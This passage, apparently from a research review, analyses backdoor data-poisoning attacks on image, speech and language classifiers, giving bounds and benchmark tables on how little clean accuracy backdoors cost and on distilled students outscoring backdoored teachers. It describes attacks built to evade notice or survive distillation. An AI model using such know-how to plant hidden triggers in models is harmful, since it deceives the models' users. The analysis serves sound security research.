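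Manoj and Blum assume that there are two classes, each with at least 2% of the inputs, and that adding the trigger doesn't change an input's true class. They also assume that the learner chooses a classifier with the fewest possible training errors and that one of the available classifiers is perfect. The last assumption may not hold for a network that scores 73% on CIFAR-100. Their attacker must also leave the learner a classifier that fits every clean and poisoned training example. Zero capacity therefore rules out adding a backdoor without reducing clean accuracy, but an attacker may still succeed by giving up some of that accuracy.

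*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* may include an example. The largest loss of clean accuracy from a backdoor was in a linear support vector machine trained on clothing pictures, with 20% of its training data poisoned. A random forest, which can fit much more complicated patterns, kept nearly all of its clean accuracy on the same pictures and gave the attacker's answer on every triggered image at poisoning rates of 10% and 20%. On handwritten digits, no model's clean accuracy changed by more than 1.15 points at any poisoning rate.

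For linear models there is also an exact result. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, consider a single poisoned example that lies entirely along a direction u in which ordinary inputs have no component. The weights split into two perpendicular parts:

w = w_clean + w_u

For an ordinary input x, the product of w_u and x is zero, so only w_clean affects the answer, and for the poisoned example only w_u does. The usual penalty on large weights also splits, because the squared length of w is the sum of the squared lengths of the two parts. Training therefore solves for w_clean and w_u separately. The learner finds the same w_clean as it would have without the poisoned example, so clean accuracy is exactly the same.

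A deep network does not divide its weights this neatly, and ordinary data usually have some component in the trigger's direction. For this general case, Peinemann and colleagues prove that the model's expected loss on clean data is at most 1/(1 − 1/n) times its expected loss on the poisoned distribution, where n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, the factor is 1.00002. The bound follows from the earlier averaging argument with ρ = 1/n. It is informative only if the model learns the poisoned distribution well.

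### When the trigger overlaps with ordinary data

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, derive a bound for larger poisoned shares, with an extra term for overlap between triggered and ordinary inputs:

R_clean ≤ R_mix ÷ (1 − ρ) + C × (h ÷ (1 − ρ))^α

R_clean and R_mix are the poisoned model's expected losses on clean data and on the poisoned mixture, each measured against the best possible predictor for that data. C and α are constants that depend on the loss function. h is the probability that an ordinary input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from the centre of its class, measured along the trigger's direction. If h is large, triggered inputs look like ordinary ones, and the model has to give some ordinary inputs the wrong answer to learn the backdoor.

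The proof covers two classes and a trigger that adds the same pattern to every input. It assumes that each class becomes less dense with distance from its centre. The trigger must also be long enough, especially if it points from one class towards the other. The attacker can alter the data but not the training process.

Wang and colleagues use this bound to prove that every attack succeeds if its trigger uses a direction in which ordinary inputs don't vary, assuming the model learns the poisoned mixture about as fast as it would have learned clean data. They count an attack as successful if, as the dataset grows, the poisoned model's loss on both clean and triggered inputs is at most a constant multiple of the clean model's loss. Peinemann and colleagues point out that the constant can be very large. A poisoned model with ten times the clean model's loss could qualify, so the theorem doesn't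 imply that the two models' clean accuracies are within a percentage point of each other.

The experiments show more directly how overlap affects accuracy. One simulation used two clouds of points, with 20% of the training examples poisoned, and was repeated 20 times. The error on clean data varied little, but it was higher when the trigger shifted points from one class towards the other. Wang and colleagues also changed the brightness of a square patch. On handwritten digits, a network trained with a barely visible patch (3 on a scale of 0 to 255) scored 89% on clean images, and one trained with a brighter patch (30) scored 99%. On CIFAR-10, a patch at 15 gave 90% and one at 30 gave 93%. A fainter trigger is harder for people to see, but here it lowered clean accuracy more, presumably because it was also harder for the network to distinguish from ordinary variation.

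None of these theorems fully explains why training finds a good solution. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) bounds a model's error on clean data using its error on the poisoned training set, but acknowledges that its bounds don't involve the training process. For deep networks, the evidence that backdooring preserves clean accuracy comes mainly from experiments.

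### Ten attacks on four datasets

Tajalli and colleagues applied ten attacks to ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Imagenette (ten classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). The table gives clean accuracy in percent at the higher of the two poisoning rates they tried for most attacks. That rate was 5%, except for Narcissus and Grond, where it was 0.7% on CIFAR-100 and 0.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. DFBA has no poisoning rate because the attacker changes the network's weights directly.

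| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | 94.7 | 73.3 | 59.21 | 87.7 |
| BadNets | 94.5 | 72.9 | 58.37 | 88.3 |
| Blend | 94.3 | 72.4 | 58.24 | 88.6 |
| WaNet | 93.4 | 66.8 | 57.88 | 86.6 |
| BppAttack | 94.4 | 73.0 | 59.36 | 88.9 |
| Adap-Patch | 93.9 | 70.9 | 56.97 | 87.6 |
| Adap-Blend | 94.0 | 71.8 | 57.59 | 87.6 |
| DFST | 95.0 | 73.6 | 59.23 | 88.7 |
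| Narcissus | 94.4 | 73.0 | 59.04 | 87.8 |
| Grond | 94.7 | 74.7 | 59.02 | 87.0 |
| DFBA | 94.3 | 72.0 | 55.95 | 87.6 |

The benchmark has 76 backdoored networks across both poisoning rates. In 63 of them, clean accuracy was no more than one point below the baseline, and 23 of those scored above it. But some networks had barely learned the backdoor. With 5% poisoning, Adap-Patch had an attack success rate of 30.1% on CIFAR-10 and 20.2% on Imagenette, so its clean accuracy is weak evidence of how much a working backdoor lowers accuracy.

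Seven of the 13 larger losses came from WaNet, which warps the image slightly as its trigger. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 66.8%, 6.5 points below the baseline, and it also lost 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 when Tajalli and colleagues used another network, VGG16. The poisoned images are unlikely to be the main reason, because accuracy was no higher when they made up 0.3% of the training images instead of 5%. At the lower rate, WaNet scored 66.6% on CIFAR-100, and its accuracy on Imagenette was also lower, at 79.1%. The trigger's faintness doesn't sufficiently explain the loss either, since BppAttack changes images less than WaNet by most of the benchmark's measures and lost only 0.3 points on CIFAR-100. Each attack had its own training settings, and something in WaNet's may have caused the loss.

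DFBA reserves one channel in each layer for the backdoor. Clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, 1.3 on CIFAR-100 and 3.3 on Tiny-ImageNet. This fits the capacity explanation, since a network that has to distinguish more classes probably has less spare capacity.

Comparing the two poisoning rates shows how much poisoned data lowers clean accuracy without relying on the clean baseline, whose score may have been high or low by chance. Five attacks used both rates, 5% and 0.3%, on all four datasets, giving 20 pairs. Clean accuracy was lower at 5% in 14 pairs, higher in four and equal in two. If the rate made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time. The average difference was half a point.

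Some of that loss in clean accuracy may arise simply because poisoned images replace clean ones. As a rough guide, suppose a network's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of clean training images. With 5% fewer of them, it would make about 2.6% more errors, lowering accuracy by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, 0.7 on CIFAR-100 and 1.1 on Tiny-ImageNet. BadNets and Blend lost 0.2 and 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, 0.4 and 0.9 on CIFAR-100, and 0.8 and 1.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. For these two attacks, learning the backdoor itself may have barely lowered accuracy.

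### Does poisoned data act as a regulariser?

On Imagenette, 12 of the 19 backdoored networks scored higher than the clean one. One proposed explanation is that poisoned examples act as a regulariser, which improves a model's accuracy on new inputs by stopping it from fitting accidental details of its training data. Koffas, Conti and colleagues suggested this in *Can You Hear It?* (2021) after backdooring speech recognisers, but added that the differences they measured were small and needed further investigation.

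They trained two convolutional networks and an LSTM, a network for sequences, to recognise spoken words, and ran each experiment 15 times. The table compares clean models with models trained on 80 poisoned recordings, with results averaged over several triggers.

| Network | Classes | Clean model (± spread) | 80 poisoned recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 10 | 90.13 (± 0.53) | 90.14 |
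| Large convolutional | 10 | 95.71 (± 0.42) | 95.85 |
| LSTM | 10 | 91.27 (± 1.22) | 91.13 |
| Small convolutional | 30 | 87.58 (± 0.45) | 87.47 |
| Large convolutional | 30 | 95.14 (± 0.54) | 93.52 |
| LSTM | 30 | 91.45 (± 0.75) | 91.63 |

Both convolutional networks gain accuracy with ten classes but not with thirty, while the LSTM gains with thirty but not with ten. The gains are also small. The large network gained 0.14 points, but if the spreads are standard deviations between runs, the average of its 15 clean runs has a standard error of 0.11 points. The small network gained 0.09 points with 20 poisoned recordings but only 0.01 with 80, although one might expect a regulariser to help more in larger amounts, at least up to a point. Koffas and colleagues found gains at all four amounts of poison they tried with this network, but they compared all four with the same clean runs, so this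 adds little evidence.

The Imagenette results have the same weakness, since all 19 networks are compared with one clean baseline. If that baseline had scored 88.4% instead of 87.7%, only six backdoored networks would have beaten it. Four of the attacks at 0.3% mostly failed, with success rates below 15%, and left networks that were close to clean. These four average 88.1%, which suggests that the clean run scored a little low by chance. Their scores could also be explained by poisoning acting as a regulariser. But that effect would have to occur with very few poisoned images, whether or not the network learned the trigger, and be absent on Tiny-ImageNet, where only two of 19 networks beat the baseline.

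Grond's result on CIFAR-100 is harder to attribute to luck. It scored 74.7% at both poisoning rates, 1.4 points above the clean network. In Huang's repeated runs of the same kind of network on that dataset, the standard deviation was 0.24 points, so this gap is about four times the standard deviation expected for the difference between two single runs. But Grond also optimises how the backdoor is distributed across the network's weights, which the clean baseline did not do, and this step could have raised accuracy even without the poisoned images. Training a clean network with the same procedure would show whether it did.

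*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) gives some theoretical support for an increase in clean accuracy. For regularised linear models trained on two overlapping clouds of points, it derives an increase caused by noise in finite training sets. The effect occurs when the number of examples is comparable to the number of input dimensions and vanishes when examples far outnumber dimensions. The paper reports the same behaviour in a ResNet18, so clean accuracy can rise for reasons other than luck. Poisoning is still not a reliable way to improve a classifier, since more poisoned data usually lowered accuracy in the comparison of poisoning rates above.

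### Triggers that already occur in ordinary data

The bound is most informative when q isn't close to zero. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, the attacker finds a pattern that already recurs in the training images and relabels the images that match it, without adding a patch. The pattern is either in a small region (the spatial variant) or in the coarse structure of the whole image (the frequency variant). If the attacker relabels 5% of the training images, about 5% of ordinary test images should match the pattern too, and a model that has learned the rule perfectly will give the target label to all of them.

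The formula from the start of this section predicts the loss in accuracy. The experiments used ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, so about 0.1% of the matching images should belong to the target class. If the clean ResNet18, which scored 69.76%, is equally accurate on matching images, the predicted loss with 5% relabelled is 5% × (69.76% − 0.1%), or 3.48 points. The table applies the same calculation to the other results, using 76.74% for the clean ResNet50, a larger network.

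| Network and variant | Share relabelled | Clean accuracy | Measured loss (points) | Predicted loss (points) | Upper bound (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, spatial | 1% | 69.99% | −0.23 | 0.70 | 1 |
| ResNet18, spatial | 3% | 68.70% | 1.06 | 2.09 | 3 |
| ResNet18, spatial | 5% | 67.22% | 2.54 | 3.48 | 5 |
| ResNet18, frequency | 1% | 69.77% | −0.01 | 0.70 | 1 |
| ResNet18, frequency | 3% | 68.17% | 1.59 | 2.09 | 3 |
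| ResNet18, frequency | 5% | 67.69% | 2.07 | 3.48 | 5 |
| ResNet50, spatial | 5% | 73.12% | 3.62 | 3.83 | 5 |
| ResNet50, frequency | 3% | 74.62% | 2.12 | 2.30 | 3 |

Every loss is within the bound, and larger shares produce larger losses, as expected. The ResNet50 losses are within about 0.2 points of the prediction. At the same settings, ResNet18 lost only about three-quarters of the predicted amount, probably because a smaller network fits the relabelled images less closely and still labels some matching test images correctly. If so, extra capacity increases the loss here, the opposite of its effect with an artificial trigger, because a network that learns the rule better makes more mistakes on ordinary images.

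With 1% relabelled, ResNet18 loses no clean accuracy. For the spatial variant, the attack success rate was only 70.23%, so the network hadn't fully learned the rule. For the frequency variant it was 99.68%, which is harder to reconcile with unchanged clean accuracy. The network may respond only to a close match with the pattern. Triggered test images contain the pattern exactly, while ordinary images only resemble it to varying degrees.

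The predictions are also approximate because the share of ordinary images that match can differ from the share the attacker aimed for. In a check on a hundred ImageNet classes, the attacker aimed for 3% with the frequency variant and got between 1.8% and 3.7%, depending on how many images the attacker had searched for a pattern.

The same experiments included four attacks with artificial triggers, for which the bound is close to zero. On ResNet18, BadNets lowered clean accuracy by 0.52 points, WaNet by 0.56, Blend by 1.32 and Refool by 1.63. Refool's trigger imitates a reflection in glass, which some real photographs contain, but ordinary images that happen to contain the trigger can hardly account for the BadNets loss. The bound applies to the ideal classifier g, which copies the clean model on every input without the trigger. A trained network only approximates g and can lose accuracy on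 inputs unrelated to the trigger. We therefore can't tell from the size of a loss what kind of backdoor caused it. Refool's loss of 1.63 points, for example, is almost the same as the 1.59 points that the frequency variant lost with 3% of the images relabelled.

A natural trigger may be worth a few points of lost accuracy to an attacker who wants the backdoor to survive distillation, because the student can learn the backdoor from the same ordinary images on which the teacher loses accuracy.

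## Cases in which the student scores higher than its backdoored teacher

Cheng and colleagues backdoored three large language models and distilled each into three smaller ones on five text-classification tasks, using only clean data for distillation. They report that the students' clean accuracy is competitive with the teacher's and sometimes exceeds it, and they attribute this to the students learning only the teacher's clean knowledge. The table gives their scores in percent, each averaged over five runs. The tasks are labeling reviews as positive or negative (SST-2 and CR), detecting offensive language (Offenseval), detecting fake news (Covid), and sorting news into four topics (AG's News). Bold marks a student that beat its teacher.

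| Model | SST-2 | CR | Offenseval | Covid | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher: BERT-Large | 93.05 | 93.61 | 82.38 | 97.14 | 91.70 |
| BERT-Base | 91.51 | 90.05 | 81.97 | **97.67** | 91.44 |
| DistilBERT | 89.95 | 91.76 | **83.89** | **97.20** | 91.23 |
| ALBERT-Base | 92.02 | 90.56 | **85.45** | 96.82 | 90.65 |
| Teacher: GPT2-XL | 93.94 | 89.88 | 83.70 | 98.10 | 92.02 |
| GPT2-Medium | 88.11 | 87.55 | **85.62** | 96.66 | 91.64 |
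| GPT-Neo | 90.22 | 86.38 | **83.93** | 96.80 | 90.67 |
| GPT2-Large | 91.66 | **91.57** | **85.61** | 97.50 | **92.31** |
| Teacher: OPT, 6.7 billion parameters | 90.99 | 94.44 | 78.60 | 96.44 | 92.32 |
| OPT, 350 million | **92.74** | 88.66 | **83.80** | 92.41 | 83.68 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | **94.97** | 89.44 | **83.65** | 92.90 | 83.58 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | **95.44** | 89.72 | **84.19** | 90.88 | 85.82 |

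Students scored higher than their teachers in 15 of the 45 comparisons and lower in the other 30. On average they scored 1.2 points lower, and the OPT students scored 6.5 to 8.7 points lower on AG's News.

Eight of the 15 leads are on Offenseval, and the three largest of those belong to the OPT students. Their teacher is the biggest model in the study, but on this task it scored 3.8 points below BERT-Large, which is a twentieth of its size. The OPT students scored about 84%, much like the students of the other two teachers, so their leads are large because their teacher scored unusually low. The backdoor may have lowered the teacher's score, or the cause may have been something else, such as the less resource-intensive fine-tuning method that the researchers used for the GPT and OPT models. A clean OPT teacher trained the same way would have helped show whether the backdoor was responsible.

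The paper compares clean and backdoored teachers only once, for BERT-Large on CR. The backdoor lowered the teacher's accuracy by 0.12 points and its DistilBERT student's accuracy by 0.38 points, from 91.84% to 91.46%. With or without the backdoor, the student scored about a point below its teacher.

Chance could account for many of the 15 leads. Cheng and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, but when Jordan repeatedly fine-tuned BERT-large on paraphrases, the standard deviation between runs was 2.24 points. If results on these tasks varied as much, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and only six of the leads would be more than twice that. Five of those six belong to OPT students. Results on some of the tasks probably vary less than Jordan's, but two tables in Cheng and colleagues' paper give different clean accuracies for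 the BERT-family teacher on CR, 93.61% and 92.77%, even though the figures for its three students are identical. That 0.84-point difference is larger than four of the 15 leads.

The user's settings could also determine whether a student scores above or below its teacher. When the researchers varied the temperature and the weight on the teacher's outputs, DistilBERT's accuracy on CR ranged from about 88% to 92%, and GPT2-Medium's from about 82% to 92%.

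### Image classifiers with control students

*Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) allows more comparisons because it also includes students distilled from clean teachers. Its attack, SCAR, produces a teacher whose backdoor stays inactive until someone distils the teacher. The paper compares SCAR with a modified version of ADBA, an older attack by Ge and others.

They distilled each teacher in three ways. In response-based distillation, the ordinary kind, the student learns from the teacher's soft labels. In feature-based distillation it imitates the teacher's internal activations, and in relation-based distillation it reproduces relationships within the teacher's outputs or features, such as how similar they are for two examples. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 teacher and a much smaller MobileNet-V2 student on CIFAR-10 and on a 50-class subset of ImageNet.

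| Dataset and teacher | Teacher | Response student | Feature student | Relation student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 94.12 | 91.92 | 90.92 | 91.77 |
| CIFAR-10, modified ADBA | 90.58 | **91.07** | **90.87** | **91.18** |
| CIFAR-10, SCAR | 92.47 | 91.62 | 91.01 | 91.29 |
| ImageNet subset, clean | 70.08 | **70.36** | 69.48 | **70.48** |
| ImageNet subset, modified ADBA | 61.56 | 61.00 | 61.16 | **61.80** |
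| ImageNet subset, SCAR | 64.28 | 63.80 | **64.32** | 63.28 |

On CIFAR-10, all three students of the ADBA teacher scored 0.29 to 0.60 points higher than it did. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of such a difference is about 0.3 points, so these leads are between one and two standard errors. The control students scored 2.2 to 3.2 points lower than the clean teacher. The order reversed because the attack lowered the teacher's accuracy by 3.54 points and the students' by only 0.05 to 0.85.

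On ImageNet, the SCAR student scores 64.32% and its teacher 64.28%, a difference of one test image. All 30 ImageNet scores in the main results are multiples of 0.04, which is what one image is worth in a test set of 2,500. The paper's appendix lists 100 test images per class, or 5,000 in all, which would make the difference two images, but then about half the scores should have fallen between multiples of 0.04. The standard ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, which also gives 2,500 for the paper's 50 classes.

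The control students classify seven and ten more images correctly than the clean teacher. The standard error is nearly one percentage point, so none of the ImageNet leads is distinguishable from zero. Chen and colleagues report no error bars, and they explain in their paper's checklist that they lacked the time and computing resources.

The researchers' stopping rule makes the scores harder to interpret. They ended distillation early once a student's test accuracy was comparable to its teacher's or slightly better, so a student may match its teacher because they stopped training at that point. The rule would produce the pattern seen on the ImageNet subset, where all nine MobileNet students finished within one percentage point of their teacher, whether that teacher scored 61.56%, 64.28% or 70.08%.

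The stopping rule also affects comparisons with the control students. A student with a weak teacher reaches its target sooner and so gets less training. It may score lower than the control student partly because it stopped early, and with full training it might have beaten its teacher by more.

Chen and colleagues also distilled the same six teachers into two other small networks, ShuffleNet-V2 and EfficientViT, and all 36 of those students scored below their teachers. The largest gap, 13.3 points, was between a clean teacher and its EfficientViT student.

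They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with an older type of network, VGG-19, as the teacher. SCAR lowered its accuracy from 92.41% to 90.53%, and all three MobileNet students beat it, by 0.74 to 1.01 points. These students averaged 91.41%, while the control students averaged 91.47%. Distilling from the backdoored teacher therefore made almost no difference to the student's accuracy, and the lead came from the teacher's loss. (The ADBA students in this experiment also appear to beat their teacher, but the paper gives that VGG-19 teacher exactly the same clean accuracy and attack success rate as the ResNet-50 one. This looks like a copying error, so those leads are unreliable.)

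The students' biggest leads in the paper, between 3.5 and 7.4 points, arose instead because the students had trained on the kind of images used in the test, while the teacher had not. Chen and colleagues took the SCAR teacher trained on CIFAR-10 and distilled it on CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes but a different mix of images. The teacher scored 68.83% on the CINIC-10 test images, and its MobileNet students scored between 72.35% and 76.22%. The experiment included no clean teacher, but a clean model trained on CIFAR-10 would probably have lost accuracy on the new images too.

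### How a teacher's loss becomes a student's lead

Wang and Zhao tested their attack, BackWeak, with control students and reported no such stopping rule. They trained the teacher on one half of the CIFAR-10 training set and distilled the student on the other. With response-based distillation, the clean ResNet-34 teacher scored 90.63% and its MobileNet student 90.33%. The backdoored teacher scored 87.97% and its student 89.79%.

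The student of the backdoored teacher is 1.82 points ahead, while the control student is 0.30 points behind. Four scores are enough to work out where the lead comes from:

lead over the backdoored teacher = lead over the clean teacher + teacher's loss − student's loss

Here the teacher's loss is the clean teacher's score minus the backdoored teacher's, and the student's loss is the control student's score minus that of the backdoored teacher's student. With these numbers,

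1.82 = −0.30 + 2.66 − 0.54

The backdoor lowered the accuracy of both models, but the teacher lost about five times as much as the student, which is the main reason the student scored higher. A user who saw only the teacher's 87.97% and the student's 89.79% might think she had gained almost two points, but a clean teacher would have given her a slightly more accurate student.

Wang and Zhao also varied the share of poisoned images in the teacher's training data. The numbers in brackets show how far each MobileNet student was ahead of its teacher or behind it. (The 30% teacher differs from the one in the example because the researchers chose the images to poison in another way.)

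| Share poisoned | Teacher | Response student | Relation student | Feature student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.63 | 90.33 (−0.30) | 89.78 (−0.85) | 87.73 (−2.90) |
| 10% | 88.71 | 90.09 (+1.38) | 89.41 (+0.70) | 86.42 (−2.29) |
| 30% | 87.17 | 89.75 (+2.58) | 88.33 (+1.16) | 85.14 (−2.03) |
| 50% | 83.97 | 89.05 (+5.08) | 86.40 (+2.43) | 81.85 (−2.12) |

The response student's lead over its teacher grows from 1.38 to 5.08 points as the share of poisoned images rises from 10% to 50%, although the student's own accuracy falls by a point. The largest lead is therefore over the worst teacher in the table. The feature student's accuracy falls almost as fast as the teacher's, so it stays two to three points behind the teacher.

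In one setting of another experiment, the backdoored teacher lost no accuracy, scoring 91.17%, which was higher than the clean teacher. Its response student scored lower than it did, at 90.74%.

A student can score much higher than its teacher even if the teacher has no working backdoor. Wang and Zhao applied a repair procedure to the ResNet-34 teacher from the example, which reduced its attack success rate to 5.76%. The same trigger produced the target answer 4.89% of the time in the clean teacher, so little of the backdoor was left. But the repair also lowered the teacher's clean accuracy to 70.67%, while its student scored 85.73%, about 15 points higher. When the same procedure was applied to VGG-16 and RegNet-Y teachers, their students scored 9 and 21 points higher than they did.

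### The extreme case

The largest lead in these three papers is 27 points, between a backdoored teacher at 27.34% and its ShuffleNet student at 54.43%. The same teacher's MobileNet student scored 51.99%. Wang and Zhao used their own 50-class subset of ImageNet, on which the clean teacher scored 74.09% and the control MobileNet student 76.29%. The backdoored teacher was therefore about 47 points below the clean teacher, and its MobileNet student about 24 points below the control.

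Wang and Zhao wrote their own version of ADBA because Ge and others had not released their code. They limited the trigger to about a third of the strength of the faintest one in the original paper and tuned the attack to succeed about as often as the original. Their teacher's score of 27.34% is therefore poor evidence of how much the original attack would have reduced accuracy. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the modified ADBA teacher scored 61.56% on a different 50-class subset, 8.5 points below their clean teacher, whereas Wang and Zhao's teacher lost 46.8 points.

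Students trained by feature-based distillation from the same damaged teacher scored only 13.89% to 19.52%, well below the teacher. One teacher can therefore produce students that score far above or far below it, depending on the distillation method.

### Which leads have which explanation

The formula can be used to classify any student's lead over its teacher if there is a control student. The table applies it to examples from both papers on image classifiers, in percentage points. The students are MobileNets unless the table names DenseNet, another compact network.

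| Attack, teacher, data and distillation | Lead over backdoored teacher | Lead over clean teacher | Teacher's loss | Student's loss | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAR, ResNet-50, ImageNet subset, feature | 0.04 | −0.60 | 5.80 | 5.16 | Within noise |
| BackWeak, ResNet-34, CIFAR-10, feature (DenseNet) | 0.08 | −1.04 | 2.66 | 1.54 | Within noise |
| BackWeak, ResNet-34, ImageNet subset, relation (DenseNet) | 2.60 | 1.96 | 2.37 | 1.73 | Also seen with clean teacher |
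| BackWeak, ResNet-34, ImageNet subset, response | 4.00 | 2.20 | 2.37 | 0.57 | Clean lead plus teacher's loss |
| BackWeak, VGG-16, CIFAR-10, response | 2.76 | 0.68 | 3.22 | 1.14 | Mostly teacher's loss |
| Modified ADBA, ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, response | 0.49 | −2.20 | 3.54 | 0.85 | Teacher's loss |
| SCAR, VGG-19, CIFAR-10, feature | 1.01 | −0.87 | 1.88 | 0.00 | Teacher's loss |
| Reimplemented ADBA, ResNet-34, ImageNet subset, response | 24.65 | 2.20 | 46.75 | 24.30 | Teacher's loss |

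A student's lead over its backdoored teacher can reflect a real loss of accuracy in the teacher even when the lead is too small to distinguish from zero. The modified ADBA student led by 0.49 points, and that lead might vanish in a second run. But its control student trailed the clean teacher by 2.20 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the 2.7-point difference between the two results.

Students often score higher than clean teachers, too, in Wang and Zhao's results. They paired three types of teacher network with CIFAR-10, and one of them also with the ImageNet subset, and distilled the teacher in each pairing into three small networks by three methods. Of the 36 students of BackWeak teachers, 25 beat their teacher, as did 15 of the 36 control students, whose teachers were clean. In each of those 15 cases, the matching student of the backdoored teacher also beat its own teacher. On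 the ImageNet subset, all six control students from response-based and relation-based distillation beat the clean teacher, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The standard error there is about 0.6 points, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain most of these leads. However, all six students are compared with the same teacher, whose score may have been low by chance.

Students outscored their teachers less often in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, where 6 of 36 control students beat their clean teacher and 19 of 72 students beat a backdoored one. The teachers in that paper were often much larger than the students, and the stopping rule ended training when a student was about to overtake its teacher.

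One group of results in that paper doesn't fit these explanations well. With a vision transformer (ViT) as the teacher on CIFAR-10, SCAR lowered the teacher's accuracy by only 0.21 points, from 84.92% to 84.71%. Six of its nine students scored higher than it did, by up to 1.23 points. Four of the nine control students also scored higher than the clean teacher, but by no more than 0.39 points. On average, the backdoored teacher's students scored 0.33 points higher than the control students, so they were better in absolute terms, not just relative to a weakened teacher.

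That average is less than two standard errors from zero even if the nine comparisons are treated as independent, which they aren't, because they all involve the same two teachers. Retraining both teachers several times and distilling each one again, without the stopping rule, would show whether the gain is real.

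## Why a distilled student can outscore its teacher

A student that gave the same answer as its teacher on every input would have the same accuracy. To score higher, it has to disagree sometimes and be right in more of those cases than the teacher:

student's lead = share of inputs that only the student gets right − share that only the teacher gets right

On the 10,000 test images, Wang and Zhao's MobileNet student scored 1.82 points higher than its backdoored ResNet-34 teacher, so it must have correctly classified at least 182 images that the teacher got wrong. It could have learned to do this in several ways, most of them unrelated to backdoors.

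Attack papers compare a student with its teacher, but distillation research more often compares the student with the same network trained only on true labels. The two comparisons can give opposite results. A student may outscore a weak teacher but do no better than it would have without one. With a strong teacher, it may improve a lot and still score far below the teacher.

### True labels in the loss

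The usual distillation loss includes the true labels, so a student can learn the right answer where its teacher is wrong. At temperature 1, minimising that loss is the same as training on a blended target:

target = (1 − α) × true label + α × teacher's probabilities

Suppose a teacher is given a picture of a cat and assigns 70% to dog, 25% to cat and the remaining 5% equally to eight other classes. With α = 0.5, the true label supplies half of the student's target and the teacher's output supplies the other half, so the target is 62.5% cat, 35% dog and 2.5% for the other eight classes combined. The student learns to answer "cat" even though the teacher answers "dog". At this α, the right class always has the largest share of the target if the teacher gives it any probability.

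For other settings, setting the gradient of the loss to zero shows when the student will favour the right class over a wrong one:

teacher's probability for the wrong class − its probability for the right class < (1 − α) ÷ (α × τ)

Both probabilities are the teacher's at temperature τ. With α = 0.8 and τ = 1, the limit is 0.25. The gap in the cat example is 0.45, so the student would learn to answer "dog".

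Wang and Zhao used α = 0.5 and τ = 5 for response-based distillation, which gives a limit of 0.2, or 20 points. The higher temperature also shrinks the teacher's gap on the cat picture from 45 points to about 4, well below the limit, so the student learns the true label. If a teacher assigns most of its probability to one wrong class and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, the student copies the mistake only when the wrong class gets more than about 98%.

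It is harder to tell how much the true labels helped the students of Cheng and colleagues, who used α = 0.8 and τ = 1. In their formula, α is the weight on the true label, so that label would always have the highest probability in the student's training target. But when they describe how they varied α, they treat it as the teacher's weight, so the target would still favor the teacher's wrong answer in many of the cases where the teacher was mistaken.

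The condition applies to images in the student's training set and assumes the student is flexible enough to minimise the loss on each one. The student has no label for a test image, so it has to generalise from such corrections. Wang and Zhao cite the true-label term to explain how a student can stay accurate when its teacher has lost accuracy. Their main experiments use a single value of α, so they can't show how much the term contributes.

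A student also doesn't need true labels to outscore its teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (*Distillation Scaling Laws*, 2025) trained language-model students only on their teachers' outputs, and some still predicted text better than their teachers. Liu, Ma and colleagues (*Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, 2026) found that adding a true-label loss to distillation made no statistically significant difference.

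### Training data that the teacher has not seen

A teacher usually classifies nearly all of its own training images correctly, so the labels of those images can correct few of its mistakes. On new images, it makes mistakes about as often as on the test set. In Wang and Zhao's experiments, the user's half of the CIFAR-10 training set held 25,000 images that were new to the teacher. A teacher with 88% clean accuracy would misclassify about 3,000 of them, and the student has the correct label for each one.

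The student also benefits from the attacker's half of the data, because the teacher's outputs reflect what the teacher learned from it. The student therefore draws on 50,000 images, directly or indirectly, while the teacher had 25,000. A student with a clean teacher has the same advantage, which may be one reason many control students in that paper also beat their teachers.

A student can learn the true labels from its teacher's outputs even when its own loss doesn't include them. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) took teachers pre-trained on a large image collection, retrained only their last layer on small datasets, and distilled each teacher on the same data. On photographs of 196 types of car, the teacher scored 55.03% and the student 73.84%. The teacher had already learned from the labels of the images used for distillation, so its outputs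 on them were probably much more accurate than 55% and gave the student most of the true labels.

Distillation accounts for only a small part of that lead of almost 19 points. The same student network scored 70.20% when trained on the labels, so it would have beaten the teacher by 15 points without distillation.

Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students on separate sets of text. The teachers could not have memorised the students' examples, so leaked labels don't explain the students' leads over them.

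### Soft labels, noise and regularisation

In 2018 Furlanello and others distilled networks into new networks of the same design, using the same data, and called the students "born-again". According to Lanzillotta and colleagues, the students outscored their teachers by about 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. Since the design and data were the same, the soft labels are the most likely cause.

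Soft labels can help a student by averaging out noise. Suppose 70% of blurry pictures of a certain kind show cats and 30% show dogs. A hard label gives 100% to one or the other, so a student has to see many such pictures to learn the proportion. A good teacher gives about 70% to cat on each picture. The hard label has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which adds noise to every training step, and the soft label removes this noise.

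Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, prove a version of this for generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. If C is the covariance of the gradient noise with true labels and C′ the covariance with the teacher's outputs, then

C − C′ ⪰ E[Var(y | x) · v vᵀ]

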